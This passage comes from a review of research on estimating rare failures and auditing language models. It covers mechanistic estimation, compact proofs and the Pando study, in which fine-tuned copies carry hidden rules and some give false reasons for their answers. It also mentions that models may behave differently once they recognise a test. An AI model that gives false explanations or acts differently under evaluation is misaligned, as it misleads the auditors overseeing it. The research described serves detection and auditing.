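Recent work on full-sized language models has mostly improved the search. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) returns to the target-token task and breaks the rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 1% of inputs reach a first score level, 1% of those reach a second, and so on for four levels, the event's probability is $10^{-8}$, but each step needs only enough samples to measure 1%. The paper also proposes new scoring rules, because underestimating the probability can cause auditors to miss a real failure, while overestimating it wastes their effort.

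Randomness in a model's sampling can also produce rare failures when the prompt stays the same. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates their probability by starting many responses and periodically shifting computation to the unfinished ones that look more likely to end in the failure. It uses the model's internal representations to identify these responses. Weighted ensemble methods split a copied response's weight equally between its two copies, which keeps the total probability correct. On safety-related tasks in both small and modern large models, the paper's method gave more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling.

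These internal signals only have to rank unfinished texts roughly, since a poor ranking wastes computation but does not bias the weights. A perfect signal would be the probability that the text will end in the failure. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that this probability, before the first token, is the number the researcher wants to know. Training a model to estimate it is also hard, since a failure with probability $\mu$ occurs only about once in every $1/\mu$ responses.

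These methods work on much larger models than Wu and Hilton's do, but their estimates still rely on text the model has written. They don't explain why a failure is rare, and they offer no guarantee about inputs outside the tested distribution.

### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

The obvious way to prove a model's accuracy on a specified set of inputs is to run it on all of them. This requires no understanding of the model, but it quickly becomes impossible as the set grows. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether knowing how a model works allows a shorter proof.

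Their models read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each is a Transformer with one layer, one attention head and no other processing. The team trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to check them all. Each extra input number would multiply that count by 64.

At the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers, and each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The head then copies each number into the output in proportion to the attention on it, so the model usually outputs the largest number, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

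This lets the proof skip most inputs. In the sequence 7, 30, 50, 12, the correct answer is 50, and the output mixes contributions from all four numbers. Suppose the model is right whenever a sequence contains only 7, 50 and a final 12, and whenever it contains only 30, 50 and a final 12. A mathematical property of this architecture then guarantees that the model is also right when 7 and 30 both appear with 50 and a final 12. The proof therefore needs to consider only three distinct numbers at a time, and it assumes the least favourable order. The computation falls by a factor of about four million, and the guaranteed accuracy is still 95.3%.

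Shorter proofs avoid checking even every combination of three numbers. Since attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, a proof can group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case among them at each step. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Floating-point operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
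| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Consider three numbers at a time | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Consider two at a time | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column gives an estimate of how many free numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions were correct. Proofs that left fewer free numbers were generally shorter.

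A proof shows more understanding of a model when it guarantees higher accuracy for the same amount of work, or the same accuracy for less. Length and tightness have to be considered together, because a proof that accuracy is at least 0% is very short but holds for any model, while checking every input gives the exact accuracy but no insight. In the last two rows, the cruder proof bounds two parts of the computation separately, so it allows a number they share to take different values in each. The better proof uses the fact that some parts barely depend on one of the numbers, and its guarantee is twice as high for about the same work.

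The procedure gives a valid lower bound for any model of this architecture, so a mistaken explanation produces a low guarantee rather than a false one. Gross and colleagues found evidence of this among the 151 models. Some proofs replace the table of attention scores with a simplified version that depends only on the number attended to. The guarantee tended to be higher for models whose real scores were closer to this simplification, even though the proof was the same length. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation between models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, and cite follow-up studies from 2024 and 2025.

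### Unexplained error

The guaranteed accuracy falls because a proof must assume that any part of the model the explanation leaves out takes the values that would lower its accuracy most, which in effect ablates that part.

Small errors can then add up to a large one. Suppose a hundred components each add an error of either +1 or −1, with independent signs. The total error will typically be about 10, but a proof that can't rule out matching signs has to allow for 100. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues separately simplified the matrices that combine to produce the attention scores. Each simplification was accurate, but the worst possible combination of their errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was trivial.

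Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors don't combine so badly, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, which would make the problem worse in deeper networks. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

### Estimates without samples

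The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made estimates of this kind its main programme. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability with about a million samples and multiply the three estimates to get $10^{-18}$. Direct sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs.

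ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs out of $2^n$, and nothing is known about its structure except that 0 is a sensible first guess for its average output, the mechanistic estimate rises only to $100/2^n$, whereas sampling would give 1. ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of a network, some mechanistic method can always be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. The explanation could be as long and unreadable as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it.

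The first full result is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks of plain layers without attention. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with random weights and random Gaussian inputs. Its algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of activations layer by layer, without running any input through the network. It summarizes each distribution with cumulants, which begin with averages and covariances. Higher cumulants describe departures from a Gaussian shape. The average computed for the last layer is the estimate of the network's expected output.

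They proved that, for a fixed depth, the best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In networks 256 neurons wide, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when they had four.

The advantage was especially large for rare events. The team estimated how often an output neuron exceeded a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Sampling becomes worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was still under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that, and it beat every alternative tested until they were nearly 10,000 times lower. Reasoning from internals beat methods based on samples here, the reverse of what Wu and Hilton had found, but in a much simpler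 kind of network.

The algorithms' advantage over sampling shrinks in deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The team counted arithmetic operations and did not optimise the code for hardware, so the algorithms are often slower than sampling in actual running time.

### From random to trained networks

Training creates specific structure that random networks lack and that the low-order summaries can miss. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the random case to the first step of a proof by induction; the harder step remains to be done. ARC hopes to follow a network through training and record each new piece of structure as it forms.

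Estimating accuracy from weights is hard even for very small trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes networks that read a sequence of numbers and find the position of the second largest. Researchers used the weights of a 10-parameter network to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. For a 32-parameter network, they did about as well as sampling and think they more or less understand the mechanism.

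ARC has not managed to estimate accuracy well from the weights of a 432-parameter network that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It found neurons that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest with one number left out, and it used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other neurons are densely connected and don't correspond to neurons in the handmade one, and the approximation errors grow as the analysis continues. ARC considers its explanation incomplete because nobody has turned it into a good estimate of the accuracy. It thinks matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

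That makes ARC's standard for an explanation much stricter than most in interpretability research. A researcher could correctly describe in detail what several neurons compute and still be unable to tell from the weights how often the network is right.

With language models, researchers also have to learn the input distribution from examples, because nobody can write down the distribution of requests that a chatbot will receive. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that this is acceptable for the inputs because nobody has optimised them to look safe, whereas training may have optimised the model to look safe. It also concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure.

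In 2026, ARC opened the narrower problem of random networks to outsiders through a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. The contest's example network has eight hidden layers, a depth at which the published methods struggle. Entrants may use sampling, reasoning from the weights, or both, and the ranking depends on accuracy and the computation used. Submissions for the second phase closed on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

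## White-box tools against black-box questioning on hidden rules

ARC is looking for explanations good enough to replace sampling altogether. People who audit language models use tools that each show only part of what happens inside a model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools help anyone forecast a model's decisions better than questioning the model does. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, to give each one a hidden rule that they knew exactly. Researchers call a model a "model organism" when they deliberately give it a trait to study how well others can find it.

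### Planting a rule and forecasting from it

Each copy answers one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates a policy. Every input has ten fields. Five have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as price.

The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields, and the team calls the number of fields used the tree's depth. A tree of depth two might first check whether the car is used, then answer yes for used cars priced below $40,000 and new cars priced above $70,000. The other eight fields make no difference. The team trained each copy on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 different phrasings and kept only copies that followed their rule in more than 95% of test cases.

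The copies also differ in how they explain their answers. One third of them learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one. For example, a copy might base its answer on whether logging is off but say it was based on whether the user has access to tools. The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

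For each copy, the team chose 100 inputs, half with the answer yes, in a phrasing the copy had not seen in training. GPT-5.1 received ten of these at random, with the copy's answers and one tool's output for them, and wrote a rule in English. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to the other 90 inputs, and the score is the share of its forecasts that match the copy's answers. The instructions and the ten examples were the same for every tool, so differences between scores should come from the tools' output.

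The black-box alternative is to ask the copy for its reasons. The team began the copy's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because", matching the answer it had given, and let it continue for ten tokens.

The copy follows its rule on all 100 inputs, so the test measures how well a predictor recovers the rule. It excludes the occasional inputs where training didn't fully succeed and the copy does something else.

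### The elicitation confounder

In many earlier tests on model organisms, an auditor with internal tools found the hidden behaviour but might have found it just as easily by asking the model. Zhong and colleagues use the term "elicitation confounder" for this problem of crediting a tool with information that ordinary questioning would have revealed. They vary the explanations to control how much an auditor can learn by asking.

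They also derive a limit on how much a tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has $D$, $V$ and $X$, and $A_1$ the accuracy of the best one that also has $W$. The gain from the tool then has these limits:

$$0 \le A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

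The term $I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)$ is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the tool's output reveals about the answer to someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. It is measured here in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss contains about 0.69 nats. If the tool reveals 0.02 nats, the gain is at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, or 10 percentage points. If it reveals nothing new, the gain is zero.

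Suppose that, without the tool, the best predictor assigns probability $\eta$ to the answer being yes. It forecasts the likelier answer and is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + |\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. The tool's output changes the probability of yes from $\eta$ to $\eta'$, so accuracy cannot rise by more than the average of $|\eta' - \eta|$. Pinsker's inequality limits how far a given amount of information can move probabilities, which gives the square root in the bound.

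The bound excludes very little in practice. Even 0.0002 nats of information would allow a gain of one point, and above half a nat the limit exceeds 50 points, which is more than any tool could add to a predictor that can at least guess. The bound also applies only to perfect predictors. GPT-5.1 may miss a pattern in the ten examples, and a tool could help by pointing it out without adding any information. A long, confusing output could also make GPT-5.1 less accurate. A measured gain therefore doesn't prove that a tool revealed something the examples didn't contain.

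### Five ways to look inside

One of the simplest copies outputs "yes" for a car if and only if it is used. For a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, priced at $37,259, a good tool should identify the car's condition as the reason for the answer.

Gradients measure how sensitive the decision is to each part of the input. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and $e_t$ the list of numbers that represents token $t$ before the first layer. The score of a token is

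$$s_t(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta(x)}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert_2$$

A token has a high score if a tiny change to its numbers would greatly change the balance between yes and no. A field's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

Relevance patching, or RelP, also works backwards from the decision to the input, but it changes the rules for passing credit back through parts of the network. For the used BMW, it scored the condition, which was the correct field, at 7.85, slightly ahead of the price at 6.82. The year scored 4.80 and the colour 0.91. GPT-5.1 also received the average scores over all ten inputs, which are more reliable than the scores from one input.

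The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, to the activations of earlier layers. It shows which tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped there. For this car, "yes" already ranked first in the twelfth layer. This shows when the decision became readable, but not why the model made it.

The sparse autoencoders came from an existing set for Gemma, with a short, automatically generated label for each feature. The version in the main comparison lists the features that, according to their gradients, most affected the decision. In the last layer, the strongest feature for the BMW was labeled "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions".

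Circuit tracing produces a graph of features from the input tokens to the answer. Each connection has a weight that measures how strongly one feature promotes or suppresses another. The graphs were so large that the team kept only features related to the ten fields and cut the text to about 200,000 tokens.

### Accuracy on the held-out inputs

The table gives the average accuracy over all four depths and three kinds of question. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way.

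| What GPT-5.1 sees besides the ten examples | Copies that give no reasons | Copies that give true reasons | Copies that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
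| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Only relevance patching and gradients beat the examples-only baseline in all three columns. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder stayed within about a point of that baseline, and circuit tracing fell as much as 2.3 points below it. Four other ways of choosing sparse-autoencoder features made no real difference.

When the copies told the truth, asking them worked better than any tool. The score of 81.8% probably understates what questioning could achieve, because ten tokens are too few for a reason that involves three or four fields, and each reason describes only the path its input took through the tree. In the main comparison, GPT-5.1 received either the stated reasons or a tool's output, never both, so Zhong and colleagues didn't measure the gain in the formula, which comes from adding a tool to an explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't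 establish the conclusion on their project page that the tools add nothing to what a truthful model already says.

False reasons lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points compared with no reasons. GPT-5.1 named the fields in the false rule more often than expected by chance (21.8% against 15.2%). But it could check each proposed rule against the ten examples, and a rule based on the wrong fields would usually fail on some of them.

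The gain from relevance patching depended on how hard the rule was. With one field, GPT-5.1 scored 94.4% from the examples alone and 96.6% with the tool. The tool added 6.5 points with two fields and 3.6 with four. With four fields, GPT-5.1 reached only 60.8% using the tool, compared with 59.0% for copying the answer of the most similar of the ten examples.

The tool was much better at identifying the fields than these scores suggest. Zhong and colleagues used an F1 score to compare the fields named in each written rule with the correct ones. On copies that gave no reasons, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. For rules with four fields, it scored 22.7 points higher than the examples alone. But a tree with four fields has sixteen endpoints, each with its own answer, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them, so even a predictor that knew all four fields would have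 to guess much of the rest.

The ten-example limit also affects how useful the tools look. With only three examples, relevance patching was about ten points ahead of the examples alone, and the lead shrank as the number of examples grew. Anyone who can compute gradients has the weights and could also run the model thousands of times. Zhong and colleagues did this to establish which fields mattered to each copy, changing one field at a time, 10,000 times per field, and counting how often the answer changed. This black-box method makes the tools unnecessary in this setting. The limit makes more sense as a stand-in for cases where auditors don't know which features of the input to vary, although here the ten fields appear by name.

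### What the readouts respond to

To find out why most tools didn't help, the team turned each tool's output into a score for every field and looked at why the scores varied. They used the 80 car-buying copies that gave no reasons and the five fields with two values. They first measured how much of the variation depended on which field was being scored, then how much more depended on the field's value, and finally how much more depended on whether the field was part of the hidden rule.

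| Readout | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Relevance patching mostly responds to whether a field matters to the decision, while the logit lens and the distinctive sparse-autoencoder features mostly respond to which field is present. In one count, feature labels that mentioned the car's condition came up 123 times on average when the rule used the condition and 110 times when it didn't. Labels that mentioned its colour never came up in either case. GPT-5.1 would therefore see many labels about the car's condition for almost any copy.

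This fits the scores well, but the analysis favours gradients, which give a number for each field directly. The team scored the sparse autoencoders by whether a feature's label mentioned the field, so a feature that carried the decision under an unrelated label would get no credit. The features chosen by gradient almost never had labels about cars, so their near-zero scores may reflect the labels more than the features. The analysis explains why a reader of these labels can't tell which fields matter, but it doesn't establish that the information is missing from the activations.

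The sparse autoencoders and the components used for circuit tracing also came from the original Gemma, and the team didn't adapt them to the fine-tuned copies. In a blog post about *Pando*, one of the researchers gives cost and fairness as the main reasons, and also worries that training these tools on relevant data would in effect give them extra examples of the copy's answers. The researcher advises trusting the negative results more than the positive ones, because each field corresponds neatly to a few tokens, which makes it easy to add up gradients over the tokens for "price", for example. This would be harder for a cause such as the user's tone, which is spread over a whole conversation.

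### A program that knows the rule is a tree

A higher score than GPT-5.1's is possible with the examples alone. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a simple program that uses no language model and never looks inside the copy. It generates 200,000 random trees of depth one to four and discards every tree that gets any of the ten examples wrong. The remaining trees vote on each new input.

The program scored 77.1% on copies that gave no reasons, 76.3% on truthful copies and 78.5% on untruthful ones. Plain gradients scored 0.8 points higher than the program on the first group and slightly lower on the other two. Relevance patching scored 2.6, 3.1 and 0.2 points higher than the program. So using the same ten examples more thoroughly matches most of the apparent gain from plain gradients and a good part of the gain from relevance patching.

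The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tools, because the program starts with the information that the rule is a tree and GPT-5.1 doesn't. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know the form of the rule either. Relevance patching was also better than the program at identifying the relevant fields (78.4% against 68.0% on copies that gave no reasons). A stronger test of relevance patching would give its scores to a program like this one, which could then give more weight to trees that use the highlighted fields.

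In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) noticed that many of the trees are simpler than their depth implies, because the answers at the endpoints were assigned at random. For example, a depth-two tree depends only on the car's condition if both endpoints under "used" are yes and both under "new" are no. Of the 20 nominally depth-two car-buying rules, 10 gave the same answers as a single-field rule on all 100 inputs.

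On average, the best single-field rule would have been right for 80.3% of the inputs when the hidden rule had depth three and 70.5% when it had depth four. GPT-5.1 with relevance patching scored 70.9% and 60.8% at those depths across all three kinds of question. No predictor could count on matching the best single-field rule, because picking the best field requires knowing all 100 answers. Still, the comparison shows that the agents often failed to find even a good approximation to the hidden rule.

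Results also vary a great deal between runs. Wang and colleagues ran the relevance-patching agent five times on one copy with a rule about fuel economy, interior and horsepower. It proposed a different rule almost every time, never the right one, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Averaging over 240 copies reduces this variation, but an auditor normally has only one model to examine.

### Seventy-eight attempts to do better

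The tools might have failed because Zhong and colleagues presented the outputs badly, so they had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, try to improve the method. It spent about 25 hours and $600 testing 78 variants of the method on car-buying copies that gave no reasons. It could combine tools and rewrite the instructions to GPT-5.1, but it could not query the copies on new inputs.

| Test | Relevance patching | Best variant |
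|---|---|---|
| Car-buying copies | 80.7% | 82.7% |
| Copies for the other two kinds of question | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| Copies that give false reasons | 78.7% | 79.5% |

The agent began its search with plain gradients and the copy's stated reasons, and adopted relevance patching within minutes. Most of the later improvements helped GPT-5.1 reason. The agent used a program to list simple rules that fitted the ten examples, told GPT-5.1 to check its answer against every example, and showed it only the four highest-scoring fields. The agent also tried sparse autoencoders, attention weights and probes, but discarded them all because they didn't help.

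One change makes the final version's output look more convincing than it is. When one field's score was clearly the highest, the program put that field into the opening words of the copy's reply, such as "no, because the mpg". The copy then completed the sentence with the car's actual fuel economy, and GPT-5.1 saw the result labeled as the model's reasoning. The sentence repeats what the gradients had already indicated, so it isn't a second piece of evidence.

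The search is fair evidence that better presentation alone won't make the tools much more useful here. It is weaker evidence about what the activations contain, since a single agent made all the attempts and people occasionally suggested directions. The agent also found that a quick test on four copies was unreliable. The same code scored 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on the next, so a researcher who stopped after the first run could easily have claimed a breakthrough by mistake. The blog post describes a person making similar mistakes. Several times, they adjusted the instructions until a tool seemed to work, then found that the improvement wasn't statistically significant or that they had noticed only the helpful parts of the output.

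### How the training affects the tools

The tools ranked in much the same order for cars, films and policy violations, but the size of the gain was less stable. In a check with car-buying copies trained on three input formats, relevance patching beat the examples alone in all nine combinations of format and explanation type, by margins of 1.1 to 6.3 points.

Planting a rule can also damage a model in ways that affect the tools. Wang and colleagues compared 80 of the car-buying copies with the original Gemma. The copies scored about 14% lower than the original on a test of general conversation, and a judge could tell their written solutions to maths problems from the original's about 77% of the time, against 50% by chance. The team then trained new copies on the same 80 rules using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The new copies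 followed their rules as well as the earlier ones did, and the judge could identify their solutions only about 55% of the time.

When the team reran nine of the predictors, the logit lens had improved most for the copies whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. Changes in four measures of quality accounted for 25% of the variation in how much accuracy with the logit lens changed, beyond what depth explained, compared with 1% for the examples alone. The logit lens's poor results may therefore be partly due to how Zhong and colleagues trained their copies, but this correlation doesn't show that the lens beats the examples alone on higher-quality copies.

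Among the original copies, those with better general abilities were easier to forecast with almost every tool, because their rules tended to be simpler. Simple rules are easier to guess, and training a model to follow one does less damage to its general abilities. The examples-only predictor helped Wang and colleagues avoid concluding that the tools work better on capable models. It showed the same pattern, although it saw only ten inputs and answers, which a copy's general knowledge can't affect.

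Zhong and colleagues had tried to limit such damage by mixing ordinary text into the training, and concluded that this didn't help the tools. Their figures are less clear. On 60 copies trained partly on web text, GPT-5.1 scored 82.8% with the logit lens and 78.4% with the examples alone. When instruction-following data was mixed in instead, it scored about a point lower with the logit lens than with the examples alone, so the gain on the web-text copies may be due to chance.

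In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) had already reported that how well white-box tools work on model organisms depends strongly on how researchers train those models. Wang and colleagues examined 19 of the models, which had learned harmless quirks such as giving bad advice on baking cakes. The logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

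### Larger models and behaviour nobody planted

Wang and colleagues also trained 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical decisions. One group gave Asian patients low doses, another diagnosed women with rheumatoid arthritis, and a third chose aggressive treatment for young patients. An AI auditor had to discover the bias. It could question the model freely, and in some runs it also had one of three tools for inspecting the model's internals, including sparse autoencoders. A judge then rated the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The test did not require the auditor to predict new answers.

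The tools tended to help with the bias about race and hurt with the one about age. For a question about an Asian patient, a method related to the logit lens produced the words "Asians", "ethnicity", "dosage" and "minimal", and the auditor's rating rose from 3.44 to 4.44. In a case where a tool hurt, the researchers added an activation pattern for honesty while the model ran. One of the model's replies then mentioned lithium, which wasn't in the question. The auditor spent an entire run on a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the effect of age.

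Race was also the bias that appeared most often in the models' written reasoning. When the models chose the biased answer, their reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time but the patient's age only 9%. The tools thus helped most where reading the model's text would have helped most, as one would expect from the elicitation confounder. The black-box auditor was also a weak baseline, since it used only 3.4 of its 15 turns on average.

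The tools have done no better on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens the predictor could examine for Gemma 3 27B, but the three tools they had tried on prompt edits still didn't help. The change in AUROC, compared with reading the conversation alone, stayed between −0.012 and 0.004.

Karvonen and colleagues think that white-box tools do well on many model organisms because a planted quirk shows up as something that isn't in the prompt. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, an auditor can list the concepts active in the model and pick one that isn't in the conversation. Nothing stands out this way when a natural behaviour is caused by something in the prompt. The same reasoning helps explain the results for hidden trees. All ten fields are in every prompt, so a list of what the model represents can't separate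 the relevant fields from the rest.

They also checked whether the tools at least suggest ideas that people would otherwise miss. For four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used natural-language autoencoders to find the cause of a behaviour, such as a model answering English prompts in Russian, they described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

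*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a blog post on the same work, notes that most interpretability case studies in the reports published with new models lack a comparison with someone who only reads the transcript, so readers can't tell how much of a finding came from the tool. In a comment, a co-author, apparently Samuel Marks, says he expects tools to be most useful where experiments on inputs are impractical. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm because it has recognised a test, and checking this would require a realistic scenario in which it could do such harm. He still counts the null result as evidence against the tools, because he had thought they might help.

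The three tools in that study all describe activations, and none computes how the decision depends on each part of the input. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding causes may require access to weights or circuits. Relevance patching and gradients use the weights, and they were the only tools that reliably helped with the hidden trees. But neither the study of prompt edits nor the study of medical biases tested them on its larger models.
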